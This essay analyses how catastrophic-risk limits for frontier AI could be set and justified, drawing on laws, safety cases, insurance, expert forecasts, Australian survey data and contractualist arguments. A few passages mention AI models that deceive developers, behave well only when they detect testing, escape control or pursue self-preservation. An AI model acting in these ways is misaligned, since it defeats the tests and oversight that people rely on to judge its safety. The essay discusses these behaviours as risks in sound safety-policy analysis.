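California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls it "very light-touch" compared with a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that covered developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires only summaries of those assessments, and only for risks from a company's internal use of its models.

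According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), developers must also be more open about how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state doesn't choose the thresholds. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable that harm must be for the risk to be "material", so the cutoff could be 1% or 0.01%.

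The law does set one standard for the estimate itself. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called a risk "low" without reasonable grounds could therefore face a penalty even if no catastrophe followed. This standard is close to requiring that a credence fit the available evidence, but it covers only what the company chooses to state, so a vague report is safer for the company than a specific one. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, so Ben can complain to the state but can't bring the case himself.

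New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers will have to implement, publish and follow their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the Act into line with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department might use those powers to demand fuller reasons from developers, but it is less clear that it could impose its own numerical limit.

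### Seoul and Washington: promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They also promised not to deploy a system if they couldn't keep its risk below the thresholds, and to describe what part, if any, the public plays in assessing the risk.

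These promises include more of what Ben wants than either state's law does, but nobody can enforce them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that six of the companies that had promised to publish a framework still hadn't done so. Governments at the summit also wanted civil society, academics and the international community to help identify thresholds, but no authoritative set has appeared.

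The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors could start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

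An auditor can tell Ben whether a company followed its own procedure, but not whether the procedure allows too much risk. Gabriel Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also argues that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest. Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessment.

### Borrowing a limit from another industry

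Several researchers have proposed ways to give people outside the company something more definite to contest. The simplest is to borrow one of the limits that Anderson-Samways and colleagues collected from other industries in March 2024, the loosest of which is 1 in 10,000 per year. A model would need the strictest safeguards if its risk without them exceeded the chosen limit, and intermediate safeguards if that risk exceeded one-hundredth of that limit. These thresholds were meant to trigger precautions, not to decide directly whether a company could release a model.

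The proposal was partly a response to Anthropic's policy at the time, which tentatively set its top threshold for misuse at the point where AI became the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. One estimate put the chance of a biological disaster with over 1,000 deaths at about 1% a year without AI. AI could then have added almost another 1% before crossing the threshold, which is a hundred times the loosest of the borrowed limits. If the risk from other sources had risen to 10%, the risk AI was allowed to add would have risen with it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues therefore wanted an absolute limit on the risk that AI adds.

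A borrowed limit gives Ben some justification, since regulators already hold other dangerous industries to it. But the strictest limit is a million times lower than the loosest, and at first each company would choose its own. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought that a government or industry body should eventually set a common standard. The choice would matter less for the invented release because, if p is an annual probability, even the loosest limit is ten times lower than the bottom of the company's range of 0.1% to 5%. Under the proposal, the company would also still make the estimate itself and be tempted to understate it.

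### A failure rate fixed in public

Levy and Perl want a public authority to fix the limit before anyone tests the system. The authority chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system has to meet it, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, ε might include glare, scratches on the camera lens and electronic noise. The test for whether the system recognises pedestrians has four steps:

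1. Draw a random sample of images in which the system correctly identifies a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered versions of each image, within ε, and record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer.
3. Check that these confidence scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, after a mathematical transformation if necessary, and use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
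4. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

The margin comes from a result called Hoeffding's inequality. For n images and a probability α of being misled by the sample, it is

margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/2,000), or about 3.9%, so the authority couldn't certify a failure rate below 3.9% even if the test found no failures. Getting the margin down to 0.5% takes about 60,000 images. Levy and Perl's example uses aviation's limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence, which requires about 2.3 billion billion images under the formula. Counting failures is more efficient but would still take billions of trials, as it would for an aircraft.

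The confidence scores also often didn't follow the normal curve when researchers tested language models on sentences with random typing errors. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rates, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest redefining ε until the curve fits again and stating which conditions the certificate no longer covers. This is honest, but the dangers a certificate covers then depend partly on which ones suit the method.

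The proposal's main advantage is that it separates the limit from the estimate and makes both open to challenge. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test with the same δ and ε. Levy and Perl say that developers can't choose δ themselves, and that it must come from a process defensible to the people affected. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to giving Ben a say over the limit. But they deliberately don't describe the process, so he might get a vote, a public hearing or just a notice.

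The developer would still help define ε, and someone would have to estimate how often each condition occurs. If glare makes the system fail on 2% of the journeys where it occurs, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate when one journey in ten involves glare, but only 0.02 when one in a hundred does. More importantly, the certificate doesn't cover deliberate misuse or inputs outside ε. A language model could pass and still help someone make a weapon, so the method suits a braking system much better than the invented release.

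### Justifying the risk with an argument

A safety case, the kind of structured argument in Google DeepMind's framework, doesn't need a failure rate. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) shows what a safety case for frontier AI might look like. The main claim is that the system won't lead to a catastrophe. Under it are claims about each danger, such as help with weapons or a model that deceives its developers, then the controls used during development, at release and afterwards, and the evidence for each control.

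Feakins and colleagues think existing safety cases for AI concentrate too much on the moment of release. These cases tend to rest on tests that found nothing wrong with the finished model. Aircraft engineers test how propellers cope with bird strikes, but people trust aircraft mainly because engineers reduced the risks at every stage of the design. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published case that presented evidence and claimed that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument linking the two. A specialist acting for Ben could spot a gap like that, but it would be much harder if the company had published only a rating.

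A safety case can therefore justify an estimate, even one expressed in words, and show how the company reached it. It is weaker at justifying the limit on acceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues say that affected groups such as regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk to tolerate, but they leave the final decision to the "risk owner". In practice this would be the developer, although most of the risk falls on people like Ben. The developer would also decide which dangers to include unless a regulator did. If nobody has the power to reject the argument, the result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves what the company already wanted to do.

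Feakins and colleagues apply Britain's test of gross disproportion to catastrophic risks. They point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to have infinite severity. If so, no finite cost could be disproportionate, and a company would have to keep reducing the risk indefinitely. Someone has to put a finite value on the harm, or set a separate limit, before the test can determine when a company has done enough.

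### Breaking the estimate into parts

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to use probabilities instead of words such as "significant" and "meaningful". They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the factors that lead to a harm. Each factor has a probability that depends on the factors before it.

Take an invented case in which an AI system writes phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords. Suppose there is a 30% chance that its messages are as good as an expert's. An attack succeeds 10% of the time if they are and 2% of the time if they aren't, so the overall probability of success is

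0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%

If a new test raises the 30% to 80%, the result rises to 8.4%. A critic who accepts the structure can challenge one of the numbers and see how much changing it affects the result.

Where there is little data, the network uses expert opinion, and each opinion counts as a certain number of observations. An expert's estimate of 10%, weighted as 20 observations, counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If researchers then observe two successes in 80 real attempts, the estimate falls to four in 100, or 4%. If the expert's estimate had been weighted as 200 observations, it would have fallen only to about 7.9%. Ben's specialist should therefore ask about the weights as well as the opinions.

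This approach would help justify the estimate, mainly to regulators and specialists. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a particular limit, and the modeller still decides which routes to harm the network includes. The approach is most promising for common attacks such as phishing, where analysts can correct the experts' guesses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the estimate would depend mostly on those guesses for much longer.

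### What insurers could contribute

Every year the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack and requires most insurers that sell terrorism cover to calculate what the attack would cost. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a cloud computing provider with malware. Some 700 companies took part in 2017, and the government spends only $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

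The insurers estimate the losses if the attack happens, not the probability that it will. The exercise would therefore do more to justify a limit on the acceptable probability than an estimate of the actual one. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses came to more than $240 billion. If an AI catastrophe cost $240 billion and a successful release was worth $5 billion, the break-even probability would be 5/245, or about 2%. If the insurers found that the catastrophe would cost ten times as much, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.2%. A company that claimed a higher limit would have to explain why its damage estimate was lower than the industry's.

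Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of insurance to calm exaggerated fears about AI. This seems doubtful if the exercise includes no estimate of how likely the scenarios are, because a detailed cost figure can make a disaster seem more likely. Insured losses also leave out much of what Ben stands to lose.

An insurer, however, needs a probability to set a premium. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance scheme that would charge AI developers according to the risk they create. If an insurer charged $2.4 billion a year to cover a loss of $240 billion, Ben could infer that it thought the annual probability was below 1%. He would have more reason to trust that estimate than the developer's own, because the insurer loses money if it guesses too low.

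Insurers have so far been reluctant to make that guess. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers preparing to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies because the risks seem too varied and obscure to price. Even if insurers did price these risks, the price wouldn't reflect the largest disasters, because an insurer that pays out at most $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion. Trout accepts that even a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe.

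### Can anyone limit a risk that nobody can measure?

A sceptic will object that legal limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe are premature. If nobody can measure that probability, no one could tell whether a company had met a limit of 0.2%, however scientific the figure may look. Companies would hire consultants to produce estimates just below the limit.

Setting a limit on a risk doesn't require measuring it, although checking whether the limit is met does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable risk is useful because it forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. Poor evidence also weakens the company's judgement that the risk is acceptable as much as it weakens the regulator's.

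A regulator can often make checking possible by limiting something measurable instead, as the NRC did when it added a guideline on core melts because it couldn't estimate deaths reliably. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a serious attempt to misuse the system and a failure of its safeguards. Nobody can measure the chance of an attempt, but the highest figure that informed critics defend is 20%. To keep the overall probability below 0.2%, the safeguards must fail against fewer than 1% of serious attempts. A company could be 95% confident of that after about 300 realistic attacks without a failure. Ben could still argue that the attacks were too easy or that 20% was too low, but those disputes are much more manageable than one about p as a whole.

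This won't work for every danger. A misaligned model might behave well whenever it detects a test, and then even a thousand clean trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The outcome again depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator could seek a compromise, such as releasing the model first to a small group of vetted users, which the EU Code lists as an example of a safeguard. That would reduce the number of people who might misuse the model, but it would do much less about a model that could cause serious damage from inside the company that built it.

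## How do expert estimates of AI catastrophe compare with the risk the public would accept?

Where the law sets no limit, surveys can show how much risk is too much for the people who would bear it. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. About half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI would otherwise solve climate change and let people live 20 years longer. Many experts put the risk above 1%, but their estimates are hard to compare with the survey result because they cover very different harms over very different periods.

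### Who estimated what

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a new set of questions every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In September the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models, and it published their median answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

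*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, collected over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field.

The risk estimates from people inside AI companies are personal opinions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave his on stage in September 2025 (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his after a colleague resigned in protest at the company's pace. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that followed.

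| Whose estimate | Harm | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four AI models (median) | At least a tenth of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
| Delphi experts (mean), for "dangerous capabilities" | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or an intangible equivalent | By late 2030 | 21.5% |
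| Hubinger | Death of all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

### One panel, two harms

The Delphi figure is about 70 times LEAP's figure for 2030, although both cover roughly the same years. Much of the gap probably comes from how each defines a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths, while a financial loss of $100 billion is enough in the Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts treat 100,000 deaths as equal to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, so the Delphi study's thresholds for money and lives are far from equivalent.

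LEAP's median expert also gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050, and a one in four chance that such a disaster, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together these figures imply a probability of roughly 15% by 2031, which is within the range of 12.8% to 21.5% that the Delphi experts gave for the five risks they rated most severe. So the two groups may not disagree much about the next few years.

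The comparison also depends on how each study summarises its answers. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

The Delphi experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the risks are likely to be correlated. They also describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not calibrated frequencies.

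Amodei's figure is the hardest to interpret. His interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", an informal term for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go really badly and a 75% chance that they go really well. The Forecasting Research Institute later described this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. But Amodei gave no date, and a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that killed a billion people would also count as things going really badly. The extinction reading is still defensible, since the interviewer had asked about extinction.

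Extinction may be the wrong harm to ask about. An essay in Breakthrough Journal criticises a study by the research organisation RAND for ruling out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, even though such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people. The essay also asks forecasters to explain how a catastrophe would happen before they assign it a probability.

### Estimates that depend on what people do

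Some estimates assume a particular course of events. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between AI companies, starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. Its lower case uses 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. In the model, these probabilities fall to 5.8% and 3.8% respectively if the companies follow a common rule instead of racing. Two people who accept the model could therefore give estimates of 75% and 5.8% because they expect different policies.

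The same effect is smaller in the Delphi study. Its 21.5% estimate assumes that companies and governments add no new precautions. The estimate falls to 12% with "pragmatic" precautions, a term the study doesn't define. LEAP's median estimate for 2030 is 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

None of these figures shows how much releasing a particular system would change the probability of catastrophe, which is what anyone deciding whether to release it needs to know. Hubinger's 10% doesn't apply to any existing product. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he said that the risk from current models remains low and that he was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic. Someone can consistently believe that today's model is safe to release and that the industry is heading for disaster. But if each release helps pay for the next model, a company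 that counts only the risk from today's model leaves out the release's contribution to the risk from later ones.

### Why experts still disagree

Definitions and assumptions don't fully explain why the estimates differ. The four AI models answered the same question about 2050, and their forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median was three times LEAP's. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, though that is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters.

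Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts to find the beliefs behind such differences. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Experts in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

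The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field infers that clearer explanations of such ideas would help.

Ignorance probably explains only part of the disagreement. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the worried group's arguments well and barely changed their minds. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Field's sample is weak too, because only one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and the safety researchers, at most about ten people, came mainly from a single fellowship. And sceptics' unfamiliarity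 with a theory is not a reason to think the theory is true. Even so, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including many who thought others exaggerated them.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) shows how much estimates can change in about an hour. It compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

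The survey used the 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but added the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". The mean answer rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose between seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

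Newcomers changed their views most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence rose more than anyone else's. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to show a trend. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the speaker helped to write the study, and no comparison group heard a sceptic instead.

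The newcomers may have learned something true, so the shift doesn't show that their new estimates were worse. But it does mean that if survey respondents have hardly thought about AI, one persuasive speaker could change both how much risk they expect and how much they would accept.

### What the Australians said

The Queensland figures come from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence 2025, whose technical report University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to 26 November 2025. Noetel, who also worked on the Delphi study, summarises three questions about risk:

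- Should AI be as safe as commercial aviation? 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed its safety standards.
- Would people wait for a safer technology? 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Would large benefits justify a 1% risk? Half would not accept it in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

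Noetel's summary gives no period for the 1% and doesn't define the catastrophe, and the comparison with experts depends on both. LEAP's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is below the 1% that half the Australians refused, but its estimates of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 are above it. If respondents imagined a disaster on the scale of the one in the Delphi study, the experts' estimates would be far above 1% even for 2030.

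### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

Noetel says AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times as risky according to AI experts. For flying, he uses a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and about 150 deaths a year. For AI, he cites a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Dividing 2% per century by 1 in 30 million per flight would make AI 600,000 times as risky, but that ratio would be meaningless because the units differ. Noetel must have calculated his ratios another way. He doesn't show his working, but the following reconstruction comes close to both.

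The 2% and 12% appear to be the median answers of superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The same groups gave 0.38% and 3% for extinction. Suppose that the world has 8 billion people, that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly 800 million, and that the expected deaths are spread evenly over 75 years:

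superforecasters: (0.38% × 8 billion + 1.62% × 800 million) / 75 ≈ 580,000 deaths a year

AI experts: (3% × 8 billion + 9% × 800 million) / 75 ≈ 4.2 million deaths a year

Dividing by 150 gives about 3,900 and 28,000. The lower toll is about 1,600 deaths a day, which matches Noetel's comparison to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day.

On this reconstruction the units do match, since both figures are deaths per year worldwide. Newer data also give a ratio of roughly the same size. LEAP's 5% probability of catastrophe by 2100 gives a ratio of about 3,600 even if no catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity.

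The comparison is still misleading in two ways. Noetel says that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the calculation spreads a century's risk evenly over every year. The four AI models estimated a 0.01% probability of catastrophe in the next 12 months, which amounts to at least 80,000 expected deaths, or about 530 times the toll from flying. Five crashes a day would also kill people steadily and with certainty, whereas the superforecasters' figures imply a 98% chance that no such catastrophe happens this century. The expected deaths are comparable, but a contractualist who thinks the distribution of risk matters can't treat the two situations as the same.

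The ratio also depends on whose risk one considers. Spread over everyone alive, the superforecasters' figure is an annual risk of death of about 1 in 14,000. Someone who takes ten flights a year has a 1 in 3 million risk of dying from flying, so for them AI is about 220 times as risky as flying, rather than 4,000 times. The superforecasters' figure is slightly below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, while the AI experts' figure, about 1 in 1,900, is well above it.

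The weakest step is converting the survey answer into a number. People who want AI to be as safe as flying probably mean that it should be very safe and that somebody competent should check it. Few can have had 150 deaths a year in mind. If everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents both asked for airline standards and did not refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for large benefits. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity means 8 million expected deaths, as many as flying would cause in about 53,000 years. So the 94% support for airline standards is good evidence that Australians want strict regulation, but it doesn't show that AI exceeds the risk they would accept by a factor of 4,000.

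### What people refuse, and why

The question about delay doesn't establish a limit either, because people can prefer to wait without finding a 0.5% risk acceptable. Waiting ten years cuts the probability of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the catastrophe is at least 22 times as bad as the wait. Most people presumably think so, unless they are ill and hope that AI will find a cure.

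The refusal of a 1% risk tells us more, because self-interest alone can hardly explain it. Take someone who expects to live another 40 years, and suppose the catastrophe would certainly kill them. Accepting the offer gives them a 99% chance of 20 extra years and a 1% chance of losing 40:

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 40 = 19.4 years gained on average

Even with the cautious weighting r(x) = x², the offer is worth 18.8 years, so people who refuse it must have other reasons. They may care about their children or humanity's survival, they may think nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, or they may doubt that the promised benefits would arrive. Under Scanlon's test, a person can object on their own behalf to others gambling with their life, but concern for humanity's survival doesn't count as the kind of personal complaint the test requires.

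Some people may also doubt the 1% estimate. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Anyone who suspects that a risk the company puts at 1% is really 5% has a good reason to refuse, but they are objecting to the estimate, not the limit. An independent check might answer that objection, but lower prices or better medicines wouldn't.

Most other polls ask what people expect or which policy they prefer, not what probability they would accept:

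| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico, US, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate, including 17% who think it almost certain |
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | Does AI present a risk of human extinction within two decades? | 25% yes |
| Lowy Institute, Australia, 2026 | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 64% yes, up from 52% in 2024 |

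The American poll, which Kommersant's *Politico* reports, also found that 48% favoured pausing the development of advanced AI and 31% favoured continuing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Australian polls by Roy Morgan and the Lowy Institute, far more people thought the risks outweighed the benefits than saw a risk of extinction, so most people wary of AI must be thinking of other harms.

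Members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed gave a 35% probability to LEAP's smaller disaster by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. We therefore shouldn't assume that the public is cautious because it overestimates the danger, since people can think a disaster less likely than experts do and still want a stricter limit.

### Tolerance as evidence

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk society is willing to accept from AI, and recommends that developers consult the public when they set it. A survey is an obvious first step, and Scharding's proposal to limit risks by the population's average preference would need survey data.

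But an answer to a survey isn't consent. An Australian who would accept a 1% risk for 20 more years of life hasn't agreed to take that risk for a better office assistant, and can't agree on behalf of the people who refused, let alone people in other countries. Using AI isn't consent to a catastrophic risk either. Someone who gave up their chatbot would face almost exactly the same risk, so keeping it doesn't show that they find the risk acceptable.

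Majority support also doesn't make a limit reasonable. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a delay, and a patient who might die during those ten years could fairly ask the 80% whether they had thought about her. The Harvard results suggest that some people would answer differently after an hour's discussion. And if 80% of people were willing to accept a 5% risk, the other 20% could still have a good objection.

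The survey offers evidence about which justifications people at risk are likely to reject. About half of the Australians rejected roughly a 1% risk in return for great benefits, so a company could hardly assume that everyone would accept such an offer. It would need to find out why people refused and address their reasons. Researchers could help by telling some respondents that the company calculated the 1% and others that an independent body had confirmed it. If far more people in the second group accepted the risk, distrust of the estimate would explain much of the refusal. If both groups answered alike, the company would have to justify imposing a 1% risk, since independent confirmation of the estimate would not have changed people's answers.

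## Can a release be justified to each of the millions exposed to it?

Whether a company could justify a 1% risk of catastrophe to the people exposed depends partly on what each of them gains, and new technologies rarely benefit everyone equally. Suppose a new version of the invented system greatly helps one person in 1,001. For Farah, who has a chronic illness, it would lead to a treatment worth 10 units. For each of the other thousand people, including Gus, it would be a slightly better office assistant, worth 0.1 units. Everyone would still lose 50 units in a catastrophe.

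For someone whose benefit is b, the expected gain is (1 − p)b − 50p, which is zero when p is b/(b + 50). Farah's break-even probability is therefore 16.7%, and Gus's is 0.2%. If p is 1%, their expected gains are:

Farah: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4

Gus: 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 50 ≈ −0.40

### Five tests of one release

An ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one at a time would allow this release, because Farah's complaint against a ban (9.4) is much stronger than Gus's complaint against the release (0.40). Anyone who adds up gains and losses would forbid it, since Gus and the other 999 lose about 401 units in total. Morgan-Knapp's stricter test, which requires that nobody have a negative expected value, would also forbid it.

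For an ex post contractualist, the answer depends on how much to discount the loss of 50 units. Undiscounted, the loss outweighs Farah's gain of 10 units, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Multiplied by p, the loss comes to only 0.5 units, against 9.9 for Farah's 99% chance of gaining 10.

| Test | Release allowed if p is below | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single complaint, ex ante | 9.2% | Release | Release | Release |
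| Strongest single complaint, ex post, discounted by p | 16.7% | Release | Release | Release |
| Sum of gains and losses | 0.22% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| No one expects to lose | 0.20% | Release | Withhold | Withhold |
| Strongest single complaint, ex post, not discounted | No limit low enough | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

If the evidence supports any p from 0.1% to 5%, the choice of p matters only to someone who adds up gains and losses or insists that nobody should expect to lose. An ex ante contractualist who compares single complaints needs the company to defend only its claim that p is below 9.2%, not a precise figure.

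That limit seems far too high, and it depends entirely on Farah. If her life was worth 50 units and she would die without the system, she would lose nothing in a catastrophe that she would otherwise have kept, so the limit would be about 50%. A company could then justify almost any gamble with other people's lives by finding one dying patient whom its product would save. This is a strong reason to doubt that contractualists should always compare complaints one at a time.

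### When small complaints count together

Scanlon leaves open when several people's complaints are relevant enough to count together. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, offers the Sacrifice Test, under which a lesser complaint is relevant to a greater one only if someone could permissibly refuse to bear the lesser harm to save another person from the greater one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. He ought to cross, despite a very small risk that a vehicle will kill him. A complaint about a risk that small is therefore not relevant to the child's complaint about a probable death.

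Curran then imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI safety research that would halve a 1 in a million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But nobody may let ten people die to avoid a 5 in 10 million risk to themselves, so Curran concludes that anyone who restricts aggregation must choose the patients. On the ex post view, this conclusion depends on everyone sharing the same fate, which makes it almost certain that the research will save nobody. If the 100 million people faced independent risks, Arthur could expect the research to prevent about 50 deaths, and he should fund it.

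Gus has a better case than the people in Arthur's country, because his 1% risk is 20,000 times as large as the one Arthur could remove. If losing 50 units is roughly as bad as dying, Gus could surely refuse a 1% risk of that loss, even if accepting it would cure Farah. His complaint is then relevant to hers, and a thousand complaints like his outweigh hers. If the probability p of his loss were one in a million, he probably couldn't refuse. On this view, p affects both how strong each complaint is and whether the complaints count together.

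The company could borrow Curran's point about shared risks and tell Gus that, 99 times out of 100, a ban would deprive Farah of her treatment and protect nobody. That is true, but most fire sprinklers never protect anybody either, and they are still worth installing. A principle that allowed every release with a 1% risk would also probably lead to a catastrophe, since the probability of at least one in 100 independent releases is 63%. Gus can object to the principle on that ground even though this release will probably be harmless.

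Curran's result may be a reason to doubt theories that restrict aggregation. According to *Summary*, an online digest of her paper, such theories seem to rule out much present work on preventing catastrophes. Perhaps no theory can both support saving the one person in cases like the Transmitter Room and give catastrophic risks as much weight as most people think they deserve.

### Releasing to fewer people, or later

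Farah's complaint of 9.4 is against a ban, but the company has other options. Suppose it could offer the system only to hospitals treating her illness, which would reduce p to 0.1%. Farah's expected gain would rise to 9.94, and Gus's expected loss would fall from 0.40 to 0.05. Both would be better off than under a general release with a 1% risk, so the company can't use Farah's illness to justify selling office assistants.

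Gus would prefer the restricted release if its risk was below about 0.8%, so restricting access would need to remove only about a fifth of the risk. But if the general release carried a risk of only 0.1%, he would expect to gain 0.05 units from it and would have no reason to want it restricted. When there are more than two options, the choice of p can therefore matter even to someone who compares complaints one at a time.

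Someone who adds up gains and losses would be stricter, allowing the restricted release only if its risk was below about 0.02%, because a thousand people would bear that risk for Farah's sake.

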